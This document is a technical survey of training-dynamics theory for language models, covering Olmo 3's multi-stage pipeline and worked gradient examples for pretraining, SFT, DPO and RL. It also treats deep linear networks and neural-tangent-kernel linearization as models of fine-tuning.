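# Theories of neural network training dynamics: how far they reach from toy models to multi-stage training pipelines

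## Training stages and what a theory of training predicts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Its weights, billions of adjustable numbers set during training, determine those probabilities. Training dynamics are the changes in a network's weights, internal representations and outputs during training. Most theory of these dynamics began with small networks trained on one fixed dataset with one objective. Developers of today's language models train the same network in several stages, with new data at each stage and a new objective in the later ones.

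### The parts of a training run

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe any deep learning system by four components: architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the formula that turns an input x into an output, written f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights together. Part of the architecture is the network's width, which in a language model is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. The data are the training examples. The task, or objective, is a function L(θ) that reduces the network's performance on those examples to a single number, the loss, with lower values meaning better performance. The learning rule states how the weights start out, usually as small random numbers, and how they move at each step. In its simplest form the rule is

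θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts the steps. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. A very small value wastes computing time, and a very large one makes training unstable. In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a batch of examples at a time and use refinements of the rule, but the basic form stays the same.

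The usual loss for a language model is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, −log p is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100.

The update equation is fully known, and researchers can record every weight and gradient. Simon and colleagues point out that this is an advantage over most complex systems in nature. The difficulty comes from applying the equation hundreds of thousands of times to data that nobody has managed to characterise simply.

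### One model from raw text to reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI published the final weights of its Olmo 3 models along with the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so outsiders can follow the whole training sequence. Many developers release only the final weights, or nothing. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. This section focuses on Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

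Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The team assembled 5.93 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% computer code, and the rest mathematical text and encyclopedias. Training of the larger model, which has 64 layers and a width of 5,120, stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 656,000 updates at about 8.4 million tokens per batch. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006 and then declined. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

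The next stage, mid-training, keeps the objective and changes the data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation of these models, describes it as adding specialised data during the annealing phase of pretraining, when the learning rate falls towards its final value. For Olmo 3, the mid-training mix held 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total. About a fifth of it was synthetic mathematics and another fifth was code. The team also added question-and-answer pairs, instructions and worked reasoning, and kept some ordinary web text so that the data would not shift too abruptly. The smaller model's average on a set of mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8. A further 50 billion tokens of training (100 billion for the larger model) then increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, and the smaller model's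 mathematics average fell to 54.4.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. The training set for the 32-billion-parameter model contained about 2.25 million examples, each pairing a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. Other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote much of the reasoning in those responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss normally counts only the response tokens. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, state that pretraining, mid-training and SFT all minimise the same loss and differ in their training data.

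The later stages require two more concepts. A policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over whole responses, written π(y | x), the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. KL(μ‖π) is the average of log μ(y | x) − log π(y | x) over responses drawn from μ. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when π gives little probability to responses that μ produces often. Its value depends on the order of the distributions. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, it is 0.51 when μ is the fair coin and 0.37 when μ is the biased one. Song and colleagues note that, for a fixed dataset, the next-token loss and the KL divergence from the data to the model differ only by a constant, so training on one is equivalent to training on the other. In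 later stages, developers also use KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point.

Preference optimization trains on pairs of responses instead of single ones. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They built 200,000 pairs, using a model with 32 billion weights (Qwen 3 32B) to generate the preferred responses and a much weaker model from the same family, with 0.6 billion weights, to generate the rejected ones. The DPO data, like the SFT data, stayed fixed during training.

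That changes with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the last stage. The dataset now consists of 104,869 prompts, and the model being trained, called the policy, generates the answers. For mathematics, code and instruction following, a program checks each answer and assigns it a reward. It compares mathematics answers with a reference solution, runs tests on code, and checks whether responses to instructions meet the stated constraints. General chat has no such check, so another language model graded those responses, and the stage is not purely "verifiable" despite its name. The goal is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them.

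At each step, the model samples a group of answers to the same prompt. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. A group in which every answer earns the same reward provides no training signal, so the team discarded such groups. Many recipes add a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model, but the Olmo team left it out to allow freer updates and reported no instability as a result. For the larger model, generating the answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens, took about five times as much compute as updating the weights. The team trained Olmo 3 Think 32B for 750 steps, then later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

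Ettinger and colleagues scored the 32-billion model after each part of post-training:

| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Factual recall (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
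| Safety benchmarks | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Mathematics scores improved throughout, while chat quality rose by almost ten points during DPO and lost the entire gain during reinforcement learning. The safety score rose by nearly 15 points in the extended run, although the only categories of reinforcement learning prompts were mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

Scores like these usually reflect one attempt per problem, or an average over several. A different measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 0.1, for example, the chance of success within 16 attempts is 81%. Two models with the same pass@1 can therefore differ widely in pass@k. Suppose one model always solves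 half of the problems and never solves the others, while a second solves every problem half of the time. Both score 50% at pass@1, but at pass@16 the first still scores 50% and the second almost 100%. Song and colleagues call pass@1 accuracy and pass@k coverage. In the Olmo pipeline, DPO raised both on AIME problems, with k up to 32.

### Four targets of prediction

A theory of training could try to predict several different things, and success with one does not guarantee success with the others. The most modest target is the loss curve, which gives the loss after a given number of steps for a given model size and dataset. Loss is the easiest quantity to forecast because it is averaged over a very large number of tokens and tends to change smoothly.

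A theory that predicted the best settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the proportions of different data, would help developers more directly. Ettinger and colleagues say that theory for post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is "less developed", so they ran each stage several times and kept what worked best. For SFT, they tried four learning rates in parallel, using 256 processors for each, and merged two of the resulting checkpoints into the final SFT model. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days that the 32-billion-parameter model needed from start to final evaluation. Pretraining settings are not obvious either. The larger model had twice the peak learning rate of the smaller one, which the team calls unintuitive and considers partly offset by a doubled batch size.

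Internal structure is harder to predict. A theory might predict which representations form inside the network during training, in what order, and from what features of the data. Simon and colleagues say a mature theory should describe hidden representations and final weights, as well as the training process and performance.

A theory of training can also try to predict the resulting behaviour. This includes benchmark scores and dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, including situations absent from training. Loss predicts some behaviour poorly. In one small mid-training trial, the Olmo team formatted instruction data with special marker tokens that had not appeared in pretraining. The model scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 49.4 for the same data without the markers and 46.0 with ordinary words in their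 place. The model had mostly kept its ability to do arithmetic, but it was emitting the markers in its answers, and the scoring program could no longer read them. A correct forecast of the average loss would probably not have revealed this problem.

### Explaining a result and forecasting it

Researchers can use a theory after a training run to look for a mechanism that explains the result, or before the run to predict a number and then check it. Prediction is a much stricter test, because several mechanisms often fit one known result. Simon and colleagues require the theory they hope for to make falsifiable quantitative predictions.

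The Olmo pipeline contains an example of each. When the team fine-tuned an SFT checkpoint of the smaller model on the preferred responses from its DPO dataset, the average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When it trained on those responses paired with the weaker ones, the average rose to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the preferred responses were of lower quality than data the model had already trained on, so imitating them made the model worse, but the model could still learn from the contrast within each pair. Earlier work on such contrasts had given them reason to expect the direction of the effect. The explanation is plausible, but it does not specify how good a response must be before imitation helps, or how large the gain from a given contrast will be.

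The choice of pretraining data worked the other way round. The team trained many models of only 30 million weights on 3 billion tokens each, every one with a different mixture of sources, and fitted a regression from the mixture to the loss on each of a set of tasks. The regression then predicted how untried mixtures would perform, and the team picked the best. In a check on the choice of web topics with models of 1 billion weights, the selected mixture beat the natural proportions on average, and only 13 of 54 tasks got worse, none of them by much. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of language model theory, describe a related formula known as a data mixing law. It predicts the loss on a domain i as

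Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ rⱼ)

where rⱼ is the share of source j in the training data and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to small runs. The coefficient tᵢⱼ expresses how much source j helps or hurts on domain i.

Forecasts of this kind are useful but explain little. Their constants are fitted, not derived from a theory of how networks learn, so it is unclear how far the formula will hold. The Olmo team found such a limit at the next stage, mid-training. It applied the web proportions it had optimised for pretraining to the web portion of the mid-training data, saw no improvement over the natural proportions, and dropped the optimised ones.

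Reinforcement learning showed a similar dependence on earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 reinforcement learning steps from two starting points. The average score reached 71.9 from the SFT checkpoint and 74.1 from the DPO checkpoint. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 42.7 and 50.2, respectively. These were single evaluations, so small differences may be noise, but the size of the GPQA gap suggests that a theory of the reinforcement learning stage would need to account for the state in which earlier stages leave the model.

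Existing theory rarely covers more than one stage of training. Gan and colleagues find current analyses scattered and confined to sub-topics. Song and colleagues observe that understanding of training has developed "one stage at a time", with scaling laws for pretraining in one literature and studies of reinforcement learning in another. The models in use have passed through all of these stages in order. It remains an open question whether theories built for a single stage can be joined or extended to predict the result of the whole sequence, and whether such predictions would cover a model's dispositions as well as its loss.

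## What changes between stages and what a theory would have to cover

One prompt with three possible answers is enough to show how the training stages differ. Suppose a model gives the answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and B is correct. The network's last layer produces a score for each answer, called a logit and written z(a). The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

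π(a) = exp(z(a)) / [exp(z(A)) + exp(z(B)) + exp(z(C))]

Language models assign logits to tokens, so the example treats each answer as a single token.

### Four objectives applied to the same policy

All the updates below come from the derivative of log π(y) with respect to the logits. When training raises log π(y), the gradient is 1 − π(y) on the logit of y and −π(a) on the logit of any other answer a.

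SFT on a demonstration of B minimises −log π(B | x). With a learning rate of 1, one step changes the three logits by (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1).

Pretraining uses the same loss but averages it over the corpus. Suppose the prompt continues with A in 60% of the texts, B in 30% and C in 10%. The average update is each answer's frequency minus its current probability, which gives (−0.1, 0.1, 0). B gains because it is more common in the texts than in the model's output, whether or not it is correct.

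DPO compares the model with a frozen reference model πref, usually the SFT model from which the stage starts. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss as

−log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / πref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / πref(y₂ | x)] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β is a positive constant. The gradient raises log π(y₁) and lowers log π(y₂), with a weight of β times a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly relative to the reference. At the start the model equals the reference, so that number is σ(0) = 1/2. Raising B and lowering A gives the direction (−1, 1, 0). With β = 0.1 the weight is 0.05, and the update is (−0.05, 0.05, 0).

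Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward J, the sum of π(a) r(a) over the answers. The gradient of J with respect to each logit is π(a)(r(a) − J) (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*). With a reward of 1 for B and 0 otherwise, J is 0.2 and the update is (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02), exactly 0.2 times the SFT update. The factor is 0.2 because the model samples B one time in five, and in the simplest version of the algorithm only a sample of B produces an update, which is the same as the SFT update.

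| Objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, frequencies 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| SFT on B | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| DPO, B preferred to A, β = 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Expected policy gradient, reward 1 for B | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |

All four updates favour B, but their effects differ. Pretraining stops changing B's probability when it reaches 0.3, while SFT and the policy gradient keep increasing it until it reaches 1. DPO also affects C, the answer outside the pair. It leaves C's logit unchanged, but A loses more probability than B gains, so one step raises C's probability from 0.100 to 0.102.

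A real network cannot move its logits independently. If u(a) is the entry for answer a in the table, a training step changes the weights by η times the sum over all answers of u(a) ∇z(a), where ∇z(a) is the gradient of that answer's logit with respect to the weights. For a given policy, the objective and the data determine u(a). Earlier training determines ∇z(a), and therefore how much the step also changes answers to other prompts.

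### Six requirements

Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) write in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* that existing theory "offers limited guidance" on training in several stages. As the example helps show, a theory of the whole sequence would have to cover six things that a theory of one stage can leave out.

(1) Every stage after pretraining starts from weights structured by a long training run, whereas random initial weights have simple statistics that are known in advance. The starting weights affect the new stage from its first step. If pretraining had left B's probability at 0.02 instead of 0.2, the SFT push on B's logit would rise from 0.8 to 0.98, while the policy-gradient push would fall from 0.16 to about 0.02. Developers consider this when they choose starting points. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares ways to apply reinforcement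 learning in several domains, runs SFT first because useful rewards require basic instruction following and coding.

(2) The objective changes. A model that has converged under one objective can still get large updates under the next. When pretraining has brought the policy to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), its average update is zero, but SFT on B then gives an update of (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1). As the probability of B approaches 1, the pretraining loss on this prompt grows without limit. A theory that treats training as descent on a single loss surface cannot describe this switch.

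(3) Some of the data depend on the policy. The target stays fixed in SFT as the model's probabilities change, but in reinforcement learning it can move too. If B and C are both correct, for example, two-thirds of the model's correct answers are B and one-third are C, because the model already preferred B. One full step towards that mixture raises B's logit by 0.47 and C's by 0.23, so B makes up 72% of the next batch of correct answers even though the reward has not changed. Supervised data can also depend on the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as SFT, reinforcement learning, another round of SFT on the best outputs of the resulting model, and reinforcement learning again.

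(4) A penalty or an early stop ties the model to its predecessor. The standard penalised objective subtracts β KL(π‖πref) from the expected reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. The best policy under this objective is proportional to πref(a) exp(r(a)/β). In the example, β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.52, 0.40, 0.07), while β = 0.1 gives B a probability above 0.999. A and C keep their original ratio of 7 to 1 in both cases, so the solution still depends on the predecessor. The Olmo runs had no such penalty but ended after a limited number of steps. A theory of such a run has to describe the policy at a given step, because the policy that training would eventually converge to would be the wrong prediction.

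(5) Later stages reuse small datasets. Olmo 3's pretraining ended before its corpus ran out, whereas its reinforcement learning drew on a far smaller set of prompts. With fresh data, each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient on all text of that kind. With repeated data, it no longer does. If a sample of ten texts contains A five times, B five times and C never, repeated passes drive the model's probability of C towards zero, even if C's true frequency is 10%. Reinforcement learning is a mixed case because the prompts repeat but the answers are new. Many solvable models avoid the problem. Patel and colleagues, for instance, use a fixed dataset for pretraining but draw new observations at every step of SFT and reinforcement learning.

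(6) An effect of one stage may appear only in a later one. In Patel and colleagues' model, a single-layer network makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision separately, while reinforcement learning gives a reward only if the whole series is right. As expected, lengthening SFT shortened the initial period in which rewards were too rare for the network to learn much. It also lowered the error that reinforcement learning reached after unlimited training, under a fixed weight norm and a learning rate chosen for the fastest immediate gain. The size of the effect does not carry over to language models, because the network is far simpler and its features stay frozen after pretraining. But the result shows that scoring a model at the end of SFT can miss part of what SFT contributed. Researchers have also reported links between stages in trained models. For example, *Understanding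 Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the pretraining loss of chess-playing language models to predict their performance after reinforcement learning.

### The case for a single process

Some researchers regard the division into stages as an engineering habit. The example gives this view some support, because SFT and the policy gradient push in the same direction. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) derives both from one objective, the expected reward minus μ KL(πdemo‖π), where πdemo is the distribution of the demonstrations and μ sets their weight. If the demonstrations always give B, the update is (0.2 + μ) times the SFT vector. The paper concludes that SFT and the policy gradient can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict".

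That conclusion is too strong where demonstrations and rewards disagree. If the demonstrations follow the frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and μ is 1, the best policy gives B a probability of 0.55, a compromise between 0.3 and 1. Training on the demonstrations and then on the reward alone would instead bring B's probability to 0.3 and then move it toward 1. Sharing a formula therefore does not make staged training equivalent to joint training.

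Song and colleagues also include pretraining. They use the next-token loss throughout, averaged over a mixture of sources, such as pretraining text and demonstrations, whose proportions can change at every step. For reinforcement learning, they use the model's own correct answers as the source and treat them as fixed during each update. A conventional pipeline is the special case in which all the weight shifts at once from one source to the next.

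The method uses the maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) objective, which maximises the logarithm of the probability of success. Taking the logarithm divides the policy gradient by that probability, which cancels the factor of 0.2 in the example and makes the update equal to the SFT vector. In practice, the trainer samples N answers, averages the updates for the correct ones, and makes no update if all are wrong. The expected update is the SFT vector multiplied by 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the probability of success. For B, this factor is 0.2 with one sample, as in the ordinary policy gradient, and 0.97 with sixteen.

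On this view, a theory would have to cover a changing data mixture largely in place of a changing objective. The replacement is incomplete because the data sources do not include preference pairs and the loss weights are never negative, so the model learns from correct answers without being pushed directly away from wrong ones. A theory would also still have to cover the choice between MaxRL and the ordinary policy gradient, because the latter gives more weight to prompts that the model already solves often. When Song and colleagues trained a model with 0.76 billion parameters on mathematics with 2% mid-training text mixed in, the ordinary gradient gave higher accuracy and MaxRL gave higher coverage.

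In the same setting, Song and colleagues tried KL penalties of several strengths in place of the mixed-in text. Stronger penalties reduced the damage to the loss on held-out text, but the strongest also removed much of the mathematical performance, and none matched the combination of results from mixing. Old data can evidently tie a model to its predecessor as a penalty does, and perhaps more effectively, but a theory would still have to predict how much the model retains.

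If anything, data reuse becomes more important. In a controlled test, models with 124 million weights were trained on 20 billion tokens of text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzle solutions, then with reinforcement learning on new puzzles. The two best configurations went through the solutions two and four times during pretraining and often continued to mix them in later. In staged runs, extending the separate mid-training stage past a certain length lowered final accuracy. The value of repeating an example therefore depended on when it was repeated.

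Some training also still starts from a network that already has structure. The puzzle models went through most of pretraining before the solutions entered the mixture, and reinforcement learning came later still. Song and colleagues accept that adapting a finished model to a new task will need a separate stage. Their evidence for merging the earlier stages is promising but limited, because the models are small, each reinforcement learning result in the puzzle test averages two runs, and staged training gave better accuracy at intermediate compute budgets.

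*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) blurs the boundary from the opposite side by moving reinforcement learning into pretraining. The model generates a short chain of thought before it predicts a token of ordinary text. The reward is the log-probability of the actual token given the thought, minus its log-probability without the thought under a slowly updated copy of the model. Raising the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The reward needs no answer key, so the method works on any document. Only the tokens of the thought receive a gradient.

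The method makes pretraining data depend on the policy, a complication previously confined to later stages. Training still has a structured start, because the experiments began with conventionally pretrained models. The method raised the average benchmark score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 30.3 to 36.0, while further next-token training on the same tokens raised it to 30.9. After identical SFT and reinforcement learning, the two models scored 42.5 and 39.9, respectively. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound, but the absolute lead over next-token training halved, from 5.2 points to 2.6.

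Individual results from their second model, with 12 billion weights, changed more sharply. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model with reinforcement pretraining scored 57.2 and the original scored 70.6. After both had the same post-training, the model with reinforcement pretraining scored 75.0 and the original 62.2. On science questions, averaged over four attempts, the model with reinforcement pretraining led by 29 points before post-training and trailed by two afterwards. Single benchmarks are noisy, and some of the early gap may reflect how well each model formatted its answers. Song and colleagues saw a similar reversal in their puzzle test, where the staged model was more accurate than every unified model before reinforcement learning but less accurate than the best of them afterwards. Merging the stages under one loss did not make the final ranking predictable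 from an intermediate checkpoint.

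## Exactly solvable models and how far they describe fine-tuning

A model of training is exactly solvable when a formula gives the state of the network at any time, without simulating the steps in between. Two families of such models are relevant to fine-tuning. Deep linear networks have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. Linearized networks approximate the real architecture's output as a linear function of the weights near their starting values.

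### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. With one hidden layer, the output is y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same map, but *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out that the extra layer dramatically changes the course of learning, because each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved this case for squared error. They split the data into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with the output pattern that goes with it. A mode's strength s measures how closely the two patterns are correlated. In data about animals, a strong mode might separate birds from fish, and a weaker one might separate robins from canaries.

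Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that the two layers give to one mode. Their product a = w₁w₂ is the strength the network has learned so far. Gradient descent in small steps gives

τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a) and τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and a follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow while a is near zero, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. The time to reach half strength from a starting value a₀ is (τ/2s) ln[(s − a₀)/a₀]. From a₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 takes about 1.3τ and a mode of strength 1 takes about 3.5τ. Without the hidden layer, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode starting from zero would reach half strength at 0.69τ. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) likewise reports that deep networks learn strong modes sooner, while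 shallow ones learn all modes at essentially the same time.

The equation can also describe a simple form of two-stage training. Suppose pretraining stops when the weaker mode has reached 0.1, a tenth of its final value, and fine-tuning continues from there. The mode then needs about 1.1τ to reach half strength instead of 3.5τ, so pretraining cuts the fine-tuning time needed to get there by about two-thirds.

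Fine-tuning can also remove a mode. If the new data contain the input pattern but no longer the matching output, s becomes 0 and the equation reduces to τ da/dt = −2a². A mode at strength 3 loses half its strength within 0.17τ, but takes 4.8τ to fall to 0.1. If training then returns to the old data, the mode recovers to half its original strength in about 0.56τ, compared with 1.3τ when the network first learned it.

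This reading depends on several assumptions. The inputs must be whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance). The initial weights must be aligned with the modes, so that each mode uses its own direction in the hidden layer. Otherwise, the modes compete and the equations no longer separate. The two stages must also share structure. Saxe and colleagues derived the exact condition for pretraining that teaches a network to reproduce its input: the input patterns in the new task's modes must match the principal components of the input data, the directions in which the inputs vary most.

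Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. In simulations, linear networks with small random weights followed the formula closely without exact alignment. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, approximately met the shared-structure condition, and a five-layer linear network learned it faster after pretraining, even counting the pretraining time. A nonlinear network also learned along similar curves on one synthetic task, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem. They do not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network enters its nonlinear regime, and a pretrained language model is well inside that regime.

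### Linearized networks and the neural tangent kernel

The other approach starts from a single gradient step on an example x. Write f(x) for the network's output, ∇f(x) for the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and χ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The step changes the weights by −ηχ∇f(x). To first order, the output on another input x′ therefore changes by

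−η χ K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how similar two inputs are, in the sense of how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. Suppose the output on x is 0.2 and the target is 1. With a loss of half the squared error, χ is −0.8. If η = 0.1 and K(x, x) = 4, a training step on x raises the output on x by 0.32. If K(x′, x) = 3, the same step raises the output on x′ by three-quarters as much, or 0.24. If K(x′, x) = 0, the output on x′ does not change.

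This formula holds for one small step in any smooth network. Using it to solve a whole training run also requires the kernel K to stay constant. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, showed that K does stay constant in infinitely wide networks with suitable random initial weights. When K is constant, the error under squared loss shrinks exponentially along each eigenvector of K, at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For real models, researchers compute K at the pretrained weights and check whether it changes much during fine-tuning.

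The mode equation helps show when a constant kernel is reasonable. The gradient of a = w₁w₂ is (w₂, w₁), so the kernel for one mode is w₁² + w₂² = 2a, which is the factor in front of (s − a). The kernel grows as the network learns, and linearization freezes it at its starting value. For a mode of strength 1, the two calculations compare as follows:

| Change in a | Exact time | Linearized time |
|---|---|---|
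| 0.001 to 0.5 | 3.5τ | 346τ |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.1τ | 2.9τ |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.37τ | 0.39τ |

Linearization is nearly exact when a network only has to refine a mode it has already learned, but it fails when the network has to learn the mode from scratch. Fine-tuning should therefore be close to linear when the network has already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining.

### Tests on fine-tuned language models

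In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this idea for very wide pretrained networks. Their proof requires the new task to be close to a special case of pretraining, which a suitable prompt can ensure. They tested RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained to fill in masked words. To classify a film review, they added a sentence with a gap and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" for the gap.

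"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" fine-tuned a language model on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, using five random samples of the training data for each. It then solved the same tasks without fine-tuning, using the neural tangent kernel computed at the pretrained weights. The kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per class, it scored 89.2 on the sentiment task SST-2, against 89.7 for fine-tuning. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, it scored only 77.8, against 93.2 for fine-tuning.

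A kernel may solve a task even if fine-tuning does not follow the kernel, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the linearized model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed roughly fixed. Eight tasks passed all the tests. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and half of the improvement is a lenient requirement, so the result supports the kernel description only as an approximation.

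The failures mostly fit the theory. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gave the model little indication of the task, and the prompts for two tasks about whether one sentence implies another produced ungrammatical text. When the researchers trained a new output layer instead of using a prompt, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning reached 16 points on tasks where it had been 3. AG News, a news classification task, failed for another reason. The kernel solved it, but the learning rate that worked best with Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, was too large for training to stay linear.

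A developer can also keep the model near its starting point by penalizing movement away from it. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. They proved a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearization under squared loss, then tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with the usual classification loss. On SST-2, when λ was raised from 0 to 50, the weights' distance from their pretrained values fell from 2.52 to 0.29. The gap between the outputs of the model and its linearization fell only from 2.79 to 1.71, and it was larger at several intermediate settings than with no penalty. Staying close in weights therefore helps but does not guarantee a good linear approximation. Accuracy fell from 91.6 to 89.3 at the strongest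 setting.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also forecast results before training from the kernel's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue after a small correction. Across four datasets, a higher condition number went with lower accuracy, but it was less informative within one dataset. On IMDb film reviews, the condition number ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which weights were trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. They consider such comparisons unfair when the number or type of trained weights differs, which limits the measure's use for choosing which weights to train.

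### Why lowering one answer can raise another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the one-step formula to the probabilities of a language model. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses their method to study unnecessary refusals, a step on prompt x with response y changes the log-probabilities on prompt x′ by approximately

−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

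G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning differ in G, as in the worked example with answers A, B and C. K is now a matrix that maps the change in the logits on x to the change in the logits on x′. The matrix A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

In SFT, a step that makes a response more likely for one question also makes it more likely for other questions with high kernel similarity to the first. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this is why a fine-tuned model may answer one question with facts or phrases from the training response to another.

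"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" describes a "squeezing effect" in preference optimization. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, and training lowers C's probability. The step is the reverse of an SFT update on C, so with η = 1 it lowers C's logit by 0.999 and raises A's by 0.7 and B's by 0.299, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.777, 0.222 and 0.0002. Although C had almost no probability to lose, the step moved nearly 8 percentage points from B to A.

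In the single-token example, this would not happen if B were the preferred answer in a DPO pair with C, because the push up on B and the push down on C have opposite effects on A's logit that cancel exactly. With whole responses, the model predicts each next token from different preceding text once the preferred and rejected responses diverge, so the two pushes act on different logits and no longer fully cancel. Probability can then move towards whatever was already most likely under the model, and the preferred response can lose probability along with the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites several analyses that found this drop in both theory and experiments.

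*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes the problem to rejected answers that already have very low probability under the model. DPO gives pairs with such answers less weight, but often still too much. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes a training method that penalises this curvature. Sampling the pairs from the current model should also help, because its own answers are rarely so unlikely.

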